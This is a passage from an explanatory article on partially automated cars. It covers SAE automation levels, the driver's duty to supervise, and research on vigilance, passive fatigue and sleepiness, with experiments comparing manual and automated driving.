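# Driver supervision and takeover in partially automated cars: why drivers fall asleep and who is responsible

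## What is the person in the driver's seat expected to do?

A partially automated car steers, accelerates and brakes while the person in the driver's seat watches the road, ready to take over immediately if the system makes a mistake. Carmakers sell the feature under names such as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), BlueCruise and Motorway Assistant. It removes most of the physical work of driving, but the driver must keep watching, even though nothing may happen for an hour on a quiet motorway. Some drivers lose attention or fall asleep. Psychologists and engineers study why this happens and how fast these drivers can recover. Regulators, courts and the public argue about who should be responsible if a driver doesn't recover in time and the car crashes. Both questions depend on what the driver was expected to do at the time.

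### Which parts of driving the car takes over

The usual terms for driving automation come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary standard from SAE International, an association of engineers. Most people in the field know it by its number, J3016. The 2021 edition was still the latest in mid-2026.

The standard divides the work of operating a car in traffic into six parts: steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres such as lane changes, and signalling to other road users. It excludes choosing a destination and route. Watching the surroundings includes detecting, recognising and classifying objects, and preparing a response. A practised driver does all this as one activity. Driving automation separates the parts, and the level of automation indicates whether the driver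 or the system does each one.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching for hazards and responding | Backup when the system cannot go on | Person in the driver's seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Person | Person | Person | Driver |
| 1, driver assistance | System does one, person the other | Person | Person | Driver |
| 2, partial automation | System | Person (system covers some hazards) | Person | Driver |
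| 3, conditional automation | System | System | Person | Fallback-ready user |
| 4, high automation | System | System | System | Passenger |
| 5, full automation | System | System | System | Passenger |

Automation at Levels 1 to 4 works only under set conditions, such as certain roads, speeds or weather, while Level 5 has no such limits. A "fallback-ready user" is someone who is not driving but must be able to take over. This is a technical term, and the law may use another name for the same person.

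An SAE level applies to a feature while it is running, so one car can offer Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 motorway assistant and Level 4 parking. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the feature to do, and no test can measure it. SAE International rules out fractional levels, including trade names like "Level 2+" and "Level 2++", because they blur the division of work between person and system. A driver using a "Level 2++" feature has the same duties as a driver using any other Level 2 feature. SAE International still considers a person who stops watching the road to be the driver.

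### A stopped van at Level 2 and at Level 3

Suppose a car is travelling at 90 km/h (25 metres a second) when a broken-down van comes into view 150 metres ahead in the same lane. If nobody brakes or steers, the car hits the van in six seconds. This is the time budget, the time between the first visible sign of trouble (or a request to take over) and the collision. Hard braking on a dry road, at about 7 metres per second squared, stops the car in about 45 metres, so braking has to begin within about 4.2 seconds.

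At Level 2, the system may well detect the van and slow down, in which case the supervising driver only has to check that it does. But it may also miss the van. A Level 2 feature handles only part of hazard detection, and according to the standard there are "some events that it is not capable of recognizing or responding to". The car then continues at 90 km/h without a warning, and only a driver who is looking at the road can catch this silent failure. A driver who spends the first three seconds finishing a text message has about 1.2 seconds left to understand the scene and get a foot to the brake.

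The car gives no alarm because the trigger would have to come from the same sensors and software that missed the van. Automatic emergency braking may still step in, but SAE International treats that as momentary help that leaves the driver's role unchanged. The SAE standard does not count a passing lapse of this kind as a system failure if it stems from the feature's design limits. By that definition, the feature is working normally, and its normal operation includes the driver watching the road. In *levels of automation*, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade body, similarly describes the Level 2 driver as always ready to take control "with or without warning".

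Takeovers in Level 2 cars can also begin with a takeover request, a signal from the car that the person must resume control. In *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023) filmed commuters in five commercially available Level 2 models and described two kinds of warning. Most relate to the driver's own behaviour, such as applying too little force to the steering wheel or looking away from the road. Occasionally the car asks the driver to take over the steering because conditions have become too poor for the automation. Drivers are not guaranteed any extra time to respond to a request at this level. In an example from the standard, the camera behind a Level 1 steering feature fails and the feature switches off just as a message appears, so the driver must steer at once. The Level 2 driver also has to judge when to use the feature. Cooper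 and colleagues note that these systems can run in roadworks or bad weather, even though their makers do not intend them for such conditions.

At Level 3, the system does all the driving within its set conditions. Braking for the stopped van counts as ordinary operation, however urgent it is. The person may be reading e-mail. If the system stops behind the van and has no way round it, it issues a takeover request. It must be able to keep driving for "at least several seconds" afterwards, while the person looks up, works out what is going on and takes the wheel. The standard doesn't give a more exact time, but says it must be long enough for an appropriate response. If the person never responds, some cars will brake to a halt in their lane and switch on the hazard lights, which J3016 describes but does not require.

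SAE International uses a fire alarm to explain how the person's duty differs between Level 2 and Level 3. People who are receptive to an alarm notice it without having to watch it. A Level 2 driver must keep watch, while a Level 3 user only has to be receptive to a request to take over. The Level 3 user should also notice a few faults that come without a request. If a tyre bursts and pulls the car to one side, the user should take the wheel, because anyone awake would feel it. The user doesn't need to take over if the glass falls out of a mirror, since that doesn't affect the system's driving.

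A person who is asleep cannot be receptive. Under the standard, a Level 3 user who has "improperly fallen asleep" is still the fallback-ready user. A person may sleep only at Level 4 and above, where the system can bring the car to a safe stop without help.

If a Level 3 system fails to detect a hazard such as a van, nobody is watching the road, because the standard doesn't require the person in the driver's seat to do so. No human is therefore in place to catch a silent failure that a Level 2 driver would be expected to notice. The distinction between the two levels is about who has to notice when a car drives badly, and it is a poor guide to how well the car drives. A manufacturer that claims Level 3 is claiming that its system doesn't need a human to watch the road.

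### Sleepiness, fatigue, distraction and inattention

A person can fail at these duties in different ways, which everyday speech doesn't distinguish. Inattention, the broadest term, means paying too little attention to driving for any reason. Distraction is inattention that occurs because something else, such as a phone or a conversation, draws attention away from the road. A driver whose mind wanders is inattentive but not distracted in this sense.

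Sleepiness, which researchers also call drowsiness, is the physiological drive to fall asleep. It grows with hours awake, peaks at night, and only sleep removes it. Fatigue is a loss of alertness caused by the task, and a break or a change of activity can relieve it. One form comes from long, demanding work. Passive fatigue, the form that matters most for a supervising driver, sets in when a monotonous task demands too little, and it can affect even a well-rested person in late morning. Cooper and colleagues attribute passive fatigue to under-arousal and boredom.

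These conditions do not always make each other worse. Some of the experiments that Cooper and colleagues review suggest that a second activity can protect a driver against fatigue during automated driving, while others suggest that a complex one slows the driver's return to manual control. A driver who is texting may be more awake than one who is gazing at the road, but less able to see the van. At Level 2, any of these conditions can keep the driver from supervising the car. A Level 3 user may be as distracted as they like, provided they would still notice a request to take over, but may not sleep.

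Studies often use two measures of sleepiness. The Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS) asks people to rate themselves from 1, extremely alert, to 9, fighting sleep. PERCLOS is the percentage of a time window during which the eyes are mostly closed, so nine seconds of closure in a minute gives 15%. Researchers usually count the eyes as mostly closed when the lids cover at least 80% of the pupil. Unlike the KSS, PERCLOS does not depend on people judging their own state, but it misses a driver who stares ahead with open eyes while thinking of something else.

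### What was on sale in late 2026

The best-known system, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is Level 2 despite its name. SAE had already advised against the term "self-driving" because people use it for quite different arrangements. Tesla now sells the system in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving, after a German regulator called the old name misleading, but keeps the old name in the United States (Lambert, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, 2026). Tesla counted 1.74 million paying FSD users in the third quarter of 2026 (Teslarati, *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for*, 2026). The driver must take control in a dangerous situation even if the car signals no problem, according to a Polish article on the European launch, Interia's *BMW i Mercedes wycofują się z flagowego projektu* (2026). In China, Tesla also tells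 drivers to keep both hands on the wheel, according to Global Times' *Tesla to roll out driver-assistance features in China*.

Other Level 2 systems let drivers take their hands off the wheel. Ford's BlueCruise allows this on designated stretches of road. BMW's Motorway Assistant allows it on motorways and will also change lanes after the driver confirms the move with a glance, according to *Mercedes'in ardından BMW de Level 3 otonom sürüşten vazgeçiyor*, a Turkish report from DonanımHaber. Drivers using these systems have even less to do but must watch the road just as closely, so hands-off driving is not a step towards Level 3, though it is easy to mistake for one.

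| System | Level | Hands off the wheel? | Eyes off the road? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla FSD (Supervised) / Tesla Assisted Driving | 2 | Not in China | No | US and at least twelve EU countries (Teslarati); rollout beginning in China (Global Times) |
| Ford BlueCruise | 2 | Yes, in designated zones | No | Available in Poland, among other countries (Interia) |
| BMW Motorway Assistant | 2 | Yes, up to 130 km/h | No | Option on the iX3 (DonanımHaber) |
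| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | 3 | Yes | Yes, up to 60 km/h in motorway traffic | Gone from the facelifted 7 Series |
| Mercedes Drive Pilot | 3 | Yes | Yes, up to 95 km/h in Germany | Gone from the updated S-Class and EQS |

Carmakers are retreating from Level 3, as the last two rows show. Mercedes began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in May 2022, but its technical chief, Jörg Burzer, has since conceded that it came too early, according to Auto.cz's Czech report *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*. Buyers could seldom use it. The American version worked only on certain motorways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at no more than 40 mph, and required a subscription of $2,500 a year on top of the price of the hardware, according to Jacobs's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. BMW gave weak demand as its reason for leaving Level 3 out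 of the new 7 Series, Padeanu reports in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026). Stellantis announced a Level 3 system in 2025 but shelved it before it went on sale, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news item *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026), which also cites the higher testing costs and legal risk that carmakers take on when their systems do the driving. Neither German company has abandoned the idea. For now, though, Mercedes is concentrating on MB.Drive Assist Pro, a Level 2 system that works in many more situations than Drive Pilot did, including in cities, but requires the driver to watch the road at all times. German customers should be able to order it in the first half of 2027.

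China is slowly moving the other way. In December 2025 its industry ministry approved two Level 3 models, a Changan saloon for up to 50 km/h on designated expressways in Chongqing and an Arcfox for up to 80 km/h on three routes in Beijing, according to UA.News' *Volkswagen receives permit in China to test Level 3 system* (2026). People's Daily Online's *Chinese smart cars accelerate from test track to commercial competition* (2026) reports that a fleet of the Arcfox cars had covered more than 150,000 km by mid-October 2026. That is a small distance for a fleet, and it is weak evidence of how private owners would behave. A second round of approvals is being prepared, according to Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* (2026). Volkswagen's Level 3 permit covers only testing, as does BYD's permit for speeds up to 120 km/h, described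 in TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026).

Tesla hopes to eliminate the need for a supervising driver. It has told investors that customers' cars in the United States may drive unsupervised from the second quarter of 2027, but only inside the zones of its own taxi service, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026). Everywhere else, drivers using Full Self-Driving (FSD) will still have to watch the road.

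## Why does supervising an automated car make people sleepy?

A supervising driver must keep watching for events that rarely happen. Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the Second World War, when British airborne radar operators searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. The operators missed more and more signals as a flight went on, even though they were well trained and had good reason to try hard. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

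### The clock test

Mackworth published his best-known experiment in 1948. Shalev describes it in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. Volunteers watched a six-inch pointer move round a plain white surface, one step a second. The pointer skipped a step twelve times in 20 minutes, and they had to report each skip. Some sessions lasted two hours. Accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour and more slowly after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

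A half-hour break restored performance completely. A telephone message after an hour, urging the volunteers to try harder, also improved it sharply. Telling them beforehand to expect more signals at a certain point made no difference.

The pointer skipped 36 times an hour, whereas a good Level 2 system may go for weeks without a dangerous mistake. This should make the driver's task harder, since people are more likely to miss a signal when signals are rare, although a stopped van is much easier to see than a skipped step. The psychologist Peter Hancock has argued that the decline in vigilance over time occurs largely because laboratory experimenters make people watch something they don't care about. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, reply that drivers in automated cars also detect fewer critical events as time passes. But they also cite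 a study in which people examining mammograms for cancer did not get worse at spotting the signs, so high stakes may offer some protection.

A person may fail to report a signal that they are able to see. Signal detection theory therefore measures sensitivity, which is the ability to tell signals from non-signals, separately from willingness to report a signal. Sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of signals reported, F is the share of non-signals reported by mistake, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Suppose an observer starts with 80% hits and 5% false alarms, and an hour later has 70% hits and 2.5% false alarms. In both cases d′ is about 2.5, so the observer can see signals as well as before but now needs stronger evidence before reporting one.

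Researchers still disagree about how often sensitivity really falls, according to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of work. When false alarms are already close to zero, they can't fall much further, so growing caution can look like a loss of sensitivity. Another possibility is that the person has stopped paying attention altogether. One group reanalysed a large set of results with a method that counts such lapses separately, and found evidence of lapses rather than a loss of sensitivity. Lapses are probably the main worry in a car, because a driver who isn't paying attention can miss even a large van.

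### Too much work or too little?

One of the two main explanations for the decrement is that watching is hard work, which drains mental resources faster than the person can restore them. *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, 2008) disputes psychologists' long-held view that vigilance tasks are undemanding. Grier et al. (2003) also argue that resources run down, rather than arousal, because people report a heavy workload during these tasks. The decrement tends to be steeper in harder tasks, and lack of sleep makes it worse.

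The rival explanation is that watching gives the mind too little to do, so people get bored and their thoughts drift. Hemmerich and colleagues cite experiments in which people did worse on an easy task alone than when they also had a second task. People also reported that their minds wandered more as a session went on, and they did better when the task was more varied.

Both explanations have gaps. Falling arousal alone could not explain why people find watching tiring and stressful, according to *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*. Proponents of the resource theory have never clearly defined the resource. Chong and Baldwin (2021) argue in *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* that it can't simply be energy, because the brain uses almost the same amount at rest as during a demanding task.

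Some newer theories assume that mental capacity stays constant but that people direct less of it to the task. According to the resource-control theory, the mind wanders by default, and the control that keeps it on the task weakens over time. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* (2022) tested this and found that vigilance and control declined together, although Hemmerich and colleagues describe the correlation as relatively small. Another theory holds that people unconsciously weigh the value of continuing against the value of doing something else. Under this theory, a driver who has watched an empty motorway for an hour has little reason to keep watching.

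Gerald Matthews and Paula Desmond tested two of these ideas in a driving simulator in 2002. When drivers were tired, their driving suffered only when demands were low. This suggests that they were cutting back on effort, since drivers who had run out of resources should have done worst when driving was most demanding. *Fatigue and Secondary Media Impacts in the Automated Vehicle* (2023) treats this result as decisive, though the drivers were steering for themselves. Still, supervising a car on a quiet road is even less demanding, so reduced effort seems the better explanation there. Exhausted resources may matter more in city traffic, where a supervising driver has a lot to check.

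### Passive fatigue, active fatigue and lack of sleep

In 2001 Desmond and Hancock contrasted passive fatigue with active fatigue, which comes from having too much to do, such as driving for hours in heavy traffic or strong wind. In 2009 May and Baldwin distinguished both from fatigue caused by lack of sleep, and argued that carmakers need to know which kind a driver has before choosing a remedy. Kreuzmair, Gold and Meyer (2017) point out in *The Influence of Driver Fatigue on Take-Over Performance in Highly Automated Vehicles* that automation may reduce active fatigue while encouraging passive fatigue.

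An experiment by Saxby and colleagues (2013) shows how the two kinds of fatigue differ. Some drivers in a simulator fought frequent gusts of wind while others sat in a fully automated car. Both groups became less engaged, the automated group more so, but only the drivers in the wind became distressed. When a van later pulled out, only the drivers who had taken back control from the automated system were slow to brake. A driver with passive fatigue may therefore feel fairly comfortable and still react late.

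The 2023 simulator study, which had 180 participants, again found slower emergency braking after automation, but drivers in the automated cars were no more fatigued than those who had driven manually. Both groups became much more tired, possibly because a dull simulated road tires people whether or not they are steering.

Chong and Baldwin trace passive fatigue to the locus coeruleus, a small cluster of brainstem cells that supplies most of the cortex's noradrenaline, a chemical that regulates arousal. When these cells fire at a moderate background rate, important sights and sounds stand out and attention stays on the task. As a task becomes less rewarding, the rate leaves this range and attention spreads to other things, including the person's own thoughts. This would explain why rewards help people stay attentive, and why turning manual driving into a game delayed fatigue in one experiment.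 But the details are unsettled. Chong and Baldwin link low arousal to a low background rate in one passage and to a high one in another.

One proposed explanation for active fatigue is that heavily used brain cells build up a load on their connections, which the brain reduces through the slow electrical waves typical of deep sleep. These waves can appear in one region while the rest of the brain is awake, which researchers call local sleep. In one experiment, local sleep appeared in brain areas that control vision and movement after people had driven a simulator for a long time, and they performed worse when it did. This is a plausible link between hard mental work and sleep, but it remains a hypothesis.

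### How the need for sleep builds up

The usual explanation of sleepiness is the two-process account, which the sleep researcher Alexander Borbély proposed in 1982. One process is sleep pressure, which builds while a person is awake and falls during sleep. The other is the body clock, which promotes wakefulness by day and sleep at night. People are sleepiest when sleep pressure is high and the body clock is doing little to keep them awake.

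In a common mathematical version, sleep pressure after *t* hours awake is S(t) = 1 − (1 − S₀)e^(−t/18.2), where S₀ is the pressure on waking and the scale runs from 0 to 1. During sleep, pressure decays with a time constant of about 4.2 hours. Someone who wakes at 7 a.m. after a full night, with S₀ at 0.1, reaches about 0.32 at noon and 0.70 at 3 a.m. If that person sleeps for only four hours, pressure starts the next day at about 0.27 and reaches 0.45 by noon. These figures illustrate the model and can't predict when a particular driver will fall asleep.

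Brain recordings show that slow waves during sleep are stronger the longer a person has been awake, and that they fade as the person sleeps. Local sleep is rare in the first few hours after waking and becomes more common later. Its extreme form is the microsleep, a brief episode of sleep in someone who is trying to stay awake. The body clock also acts on the locus coeruleus, so the time of day affects passive fatigue as well as sleepiness.

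### Does monotony create sleepiness or reveal it?

Some sleep researchers hold that monotony only removes the stimulation that was hiding people's sleepiness, rather than causing it. The two-process account fits this claim, since it includes hours awake and time of day but not boredom. Robert Wilkinson's experiments around 1960 also support it. People who had missed a night's sleep did badly on long, unstimulating tests, but not when he made the task complex or arousing.

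Mackworth's results show that monotony also impairs attention in a way that sleep pressure doesn't explain. His volunteers recovered after a half-hour break, and even a telephone message helped them, though a message can't reduce sleep pressure. Long drives can also impair attention in the daytime, beyond the effects of sleep loss and the body clock.

It is less clear whether monotony can make a fully rested person fall asleep. Bored people may describe themselves as sleepy, so ratings of tiredness can't answer the question. Many people who seem rested have also slept too little. The BMW simulator study by Kreuzmair and colleagues can't separate the effects of monotony from those of lack of sleep, because its 22 drivers had slept for 4.3 hours on average, began at 6 a.m. and had nothing to do during the automated drive. A better test would compare rested and sleep-deprived drivers on both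 dull and lively roads, and record their brain activity.

The evidence so far suggests that monotony can make almost anyone inattentive, but that falling asleep depends mainly on sleep pressure and the body clock. A rested driver at noon may therefore stop paying attention, but is less likely to fall asleep than a tired driver at night.

| Explanation | Rested driver at noon | Tired driver at 3 a.m. |
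|---|---|---|
| Watching drains mental resources | Misses more as time passes, especially in demanding traffic; a break helps | Starts with fewer resources and declines sooner |
| Watching gives the mind too little to do | Mind wanders on an empty road; a livelier road or a conversation helps | Mind wanders in the same way, with less traffic to hold attention |
| Two-process account | Stays awake even if the drive is dull | May fall asleep; activity can hide sleepiness for a while, but only sleep removes it |

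A driver at night faces all three problems at once. In an ordinary car, a driver who nods off soon drifts out of the lane, and the movement or a rumble strip may wake them. A car that keeps steering itself also removes this crude warning, so a microsleep can more easily turn into a longer sleep.

### Bainbridge's argument, and the growth of trust

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), long before automated cars went on sale. She wrote about factories and power plants, with some examples from aircraft. Engineers automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, but they leave the operator to do whatever they could not automate. That usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

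Citing Mackworth's research, Bainbridge argued that even a highly motivated person can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. The system therefore needs an alarm. But someone then has to notice when the alarm fails, and an operator won't check properly if the equipment has worked acceptably for a long time. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can "write down numbers without noticing what they are". A car that checks for hands on the wheel has the same weakness, since a driver can hold the wheel while thinking about something else.

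If a computer decides faster and from more information than a person can handle, the person can't check each decision as it happens. Automation can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it until it becomes too large to correct. And an operator who rarely takes control gets out of practice, even though the situations that need a human are often the hardest. Bainbridge thought the most successful automatic systems might therefore need the greatest investment in operator training.

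Bainbridge overstated the problem when she called it "humanly impossible" to monitor for unlikely faults. Mackworth's volunteers got worse at monitoring but could still do it, and in several early experiments people still caught more than half of the signals at the end of sessions lasting 80 minutes or more. That may be acceptable for a factory display, but it would be alarming in a car if each missed signal could lead to a crash.

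Researchers call checking a system less often than its reliability justifies automation complacency. Drivers can learn it from uneventful trips, which give them more reason to trust the car and make looking up from a phone seem pointless. But a run of good trips is weaker evidence than it feels. If failures occur at random and at a constant rate, the highest rate consistent with *n* trouble-free hours, at 95% confidence, is about 3/*n* per hour. A commuter who supervises the car for an hour each working day has about 100 trouble-free hours after five months, which isn't enough to rule out a dangerous failure every 34 hours on average.

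More reliable automation can therefore improve safety less than expected. Suppose a car makes a dangerous error every 100 hours and its driver misses one in ten, so one error goes uncaught every 1,000 hours. If the maker cuts errors to one every 1,000 hours but the driver now misses half of them, one goes uncaught every 2,000 hours. Making the car ten times more reliable has made the driver and car together only twice as safe.

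Bainbridge considered keeping operators alert by giving them more events to detect, but warned against adding artificial failures, since operators would then stop trusting the machine. Trust is different from sleepiness, since a driver who trusts the car too much may be wide awake and watching a film. But that driver has less reason to fight sleep and may be more willing to close their eyes for a moment.

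### Falling asleep by accident and napping on purpose

Some drivers decide to take a nap, and others fall asleep while trying to stay awake because sleep pressure overcomes their effort. Drivers who fall asleep involuntarily may not see it coming and may not remember a microsleep afterwards. The useful remedies are enough sleep before the journey, a warning early enough to act on, and somewhere safe to stop for a nap. Telling these drivers that the car needs supervision does little good, because they may already know.

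A driver who naps deliberately either thinks the car can manage alone or accepts the risk. To prevent this, it helps to explain what the system can't do, make the monitoring hard to defeat and enforce the rules. More sleep the night before might remove the temptation, but wouldn't correct the driver's belief about the car. Kreuzmair and colleagues foresaw this kind of misuse at Level 3 and argued that driver monitoring should address it. Some Level 2 drivers also admit to napping.

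The distinction between falling asleep accidentally and deliberately isn't always clear. A driver who turns on the automation because they are too tired to steer may not have decided to sleep, but has chosen a situation in which sleep is likely. The driver's intention affects the remedy and perhaps the blame, but it makes little difference to the immediate danger, since the driver may be slow and confused on waking in either case.

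### Why some drivers are more susceptible

People differ greatly in how quickly they tire. Kreuzmair and colleagues found that fatigue varied so much, both between people and in the same person at different times, that they timed takeover requests by each driver's observed level of sleepiness rather than by the clock. Only six of the 83 takeovers came when a driver was beginning to fall asleep, even though the drivers had slept little and could spend up to two and a half hours in the simulator. Similarly, in vigilance studies, a group's average performance usually drops quickly at first and then levels off, but few individuals follow that curve closely.

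Personality accounts for some of the variation in how fatigued drivers become. Before the drive, the 180 participants in *Fatigue and Secondary Media Impacts* completed a questionnaire about how easily driving tires them. One item was "When driving for several hours, I become more drowsy or sleepy". Those with high scores became more fatigued in the simulator, and especially more tired. This pattern was the same in manual and automated cars, although the researchers had expected automation to affect these drivers most. All the participants were students aged 18 to 30, so the result may not apply to older drivers or to people who drive for a living.

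On a dull drive, drivers who avoid dealing with a problem tend to tire more than those who concentrate on the task, and seeing the drive as a challenge seems to protect against fatigue. In studies of other tasks, people low in conscientiousness become fatigued most consistently. Attention can also suffer when people work outside their best hours, particularly if they naturally go to bed late, so a night owl may be less attentive than an early riser on an early commute.

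## How much sleepier do drivers become in experiments?

To find out whether automation makes drivers sleepy, researchers have to compare similar people on similar roads with the automation on and off. Otherwise the late hour, lack of sleep or a dull road could explain the result. Experiments between 2016 and 2023 found effects ranging from large to none. They differed in how long participants had slept, what participants were allowed to do and whether they were on a real road.

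### Day and night on a Swedish motorway

Ahlström, Zemblys and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of partially automated driving on the development of driver sleepiness*, compared manual and Level 2 driving among 89 people on a public motorway. They expected automation to cause passive fatigue. Each person was due to make four drives, using each mode once by day and once at night.

According to *Detecting Driver Sleepiness Using Consumer Wearable Devices in Manual and Partial* (Lu, Karlsson and colleagues, 2022), the participants, aged 20 to 59, drove a Volvo V60 or XC90 for 180 km on the E4, from Linköping to Gränna and back, where the speed limit is 120 km/h. They drove manually on one day and with automation on another, and the researchers balanced the order. On each day they drove first at 3 or 5 p.m. and again at 1 or 3 a.m., without sleeping in between. The researchers told them to sleep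 at least seven hours on each of the three previous nights. A test leader with a second set of controls sat in the car, asked for a KSS rating every five minutes and otherwise kept quiet.

Driving at night increased sleepiness much more than automation did. At night, drivers felt far sleepier, and their blinks, PERCLOS (the share of time the eyes are mostly closed), pupils and heart rate all changed in ways consistent with sleepiness. Automation raised the sleepiness ratings slightly, lengthened blinks, narrowed the pupils and slowed the heart. It also strengthened alpha and theta brain waves, which usually grow as people become drowsy. High levels of sleepiness occurred mainly at night, and automation had little or no effect during the day.

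Lu and colleagues analysed the 43 drivers who had usable heart recordings from all four drives. These drivers rated 545 of 3,230 five-minute periods above 7 on the KSS, which means that they were making an effort to stay awake. Of those sleepy periods, 526 came at night and 19 by day, but the split between automated and manual driving was nearly even, at 280 and 265. The difference of 15 periods amounts to 75 minutes across all 43 drivers.

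A count like this misses smaller changes, such as a driver moving from 5 to 6, so it doesn't contradict the slight overall rise that Ahlström and colleagues found. It may also leave out some of the sleepiest people, because the researchers called off four drives when the driver became hazardous, and Lu and colleagues kept only drivers with complete data. Drivers also varied widely, averaging 12.7 sleepy periods with a standard deviation of 11.0.

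The night result combines several causes that the experiment can't separate. By 3 a.m. the participants had been awake since the morning, their body clocks favoured sleep, and they had already driven 180 km that day. The comparison between manual and automated driving is easier to interpret because the same people drove in both modes at the same hours.

### Larger effects in simulators

Flynn-Evans, Wong and colleagues at NASA (2021) found a clearer effect of automation in people who had followed their usual sleep schedules. Their paper, *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness relative to manually controlled driving*, reports three simulator experiments with 59 people in total. Each person completed two drives of about 48 minutes in random order, one driving manually and the other monitoring a self-driving car with their hands on the wheel. The second experiment repeated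 the first, and in the third the participants listened to music of their choice.

Electrodes recorded slow rolling eye movements, which typically appear as a person falls asleep. After each drive, the participants rated their sleepiness and took a five-minute reaction test, in which a response slower than half a second counted as a lapse. The table shows the averages, with the manual drive first. The figures in brackets are effect sizes, the difference between the two drives in standard deviations. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

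| Experiment | KSS after the drive | Slow eye movements during the drive | Lapses in the test afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 19 people | 5.4 and 6.9 (0.61) | 5.0 and 14.5 (0.79) | 1.0 and 2.3 (0.58) |
| Repeat, 20 people | 5.5 and 6.6 (0.51) | 0.8 and 6.9 (1.05) | 0.6 and 1.7 (0.43) |
| With music, 20 people | 4.7 and 5.9 (0.52) | 0.8 and 5.8 (0.68) | 0.8 and 0.5 (no significant difference) |

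Supervising the car added between 1.2 and 1.5 points to the sleepiness rating, but the strength of the participants' brain waves didn't differ consistently between the two drives. Activity at different points on the scalp was less synchronised when they were supervising. The lapse figures from the first experiment come from only nine people. Drivers who listened to music still became sleepier but had no extra lapses. Music may not be the reason they had none, since different people took part in each experiment.

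The participants had averaged only about six hours of sleep a night over the previous two weeks, according to wrist monitors. Flynn-Evans and colleagues argue that the automation revealed existing sleepiness rather than causing it. If so, the people who slept least should have been affected most. That pattern appeared in the second experiment, but it was not statistically significant in the first and was absent in the third. The evidence for this explanation is therefore weaker than the evidence for the effect itself.

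A 2016 German experiment with Level 3 automation produced an even larger difference. In *Asleep behind the automated wheel*, Vogelpohl, Kühn and colleagues divided 60 people into four groups of 15. Two groups had slept less than five hours on average and came to the simulator between 8 p.m. and midnight. The other two had slept almost eight hours and came during the day. In each pair, one group drove manually and the other had an automated car.

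*Tiredness and level 3*, published in 2017 by UDV, the German insurers' accident research institute, describes how trained raters watched the drivers' faces on video and scored their tiredness every five minutes from 0 (alert) to 8 (momentarily nodding off). Moderate tiredness began at a score of 3, when drivers closed their eyes for half a second to a second at a time, stared without blinking or stretched.

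| Group | Time until half the drivers were moderately tired |
|---|---|
| Automated, short of sleep | About 20 minutes |
| Automated, rested | About 35 minutes |
| Manual, short of sleep | About 40 minutes |
| Manual, rested | Not reached in about an hour |

After 55 minutes in this simulator, rested drivers had an average score of 3.2 in the automated car and 0.5 in the manual one. Rested drivers using automation reached moderate tiredness slightly sooner than sleep-deprived drivers driving manually. This is almost the reverse of the Swedish result, in which lack of sleep and the late hour mattered far more than automation.

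Vogelpohl and colleagues concluded that about 30 minutes of automated driving, or 15 for people short of sleep, may leave up to half of drivers "drowsy or falling asleep". Most of that half showed only moderate signs of drowsiness, but several drivers closed their eyes for long periods or dozed off. In both groups, it took slightly longer than these round figures suggest for half the drivers to become drowsy. For the sleep-deprived group, the conference abstract gives 25 minutes and UDV gives 20.

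The drivers in the automated cars were also in an unusual position for Level 3 users, because the researchers told them they didn't need to monitor the system constantly but had asked them to leave their phones outside and gave them nothing else to do. UDV recommended that Level 3 drives without another activity last no more than 15 minutes, and suggested that the car might offer drivers something to do. The time limit makes little sense for a driver who already has another activity.

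Drivers became sleepy fastest in *Drowsiness in conditional automation* (Goncalves, Happee and Bengler, 2016). Fifteen people sat in a simulated automated car until they rated themselves at level 5 or above on the seven-level Stanford Sleepiness Scale. Most did so within 15 minutes. The average was about 13 minutes, which the paper misprints as seconds, with a standard deviation of about nine minutes. Conditional automation means Level 3, but the participants had to watch the road the whole time, as in a Level 2 car.

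Goncalves and colleagues made drowsiness likely. The participants came between 2 and 4 p.m., after lunch and without coffee, and sat with their hands in their laps. The road was straight and endless, with no other vehicles, trees or billboards. But the researchers excluded anyone who had slept poorly in the previous two days.

The drivers' eyes showed little sign of the drowsiness they reported. Their average PERCLOS was 5%, compared with 3% in a group who had been in the automated car for only three minutes, and the difference was not statistically significant. Either the drivers felt drowsy before their eyes showed it, or they reported drowsiness because they knew the experiment was about it. Nobody drove the same empty road manually, so the result can't show how much of the drowsiness came from automation.

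Saito, Itoh and Inagaki, in *Bringing a Vehicle to a Controlled Stop*, also created these conditions on purpose, so that they could test a safety system on drowsy drivers. They had 20 students supervise a car on a straight simulated expressway for an hour after lunch, without caffeine and in a room kept at 26 °C. Such a design produces plenty of sleepy drivers, but researchers can't use it to estimate how common such drivers are in traffic.

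### No measurable increase on commutes or in truck platoons

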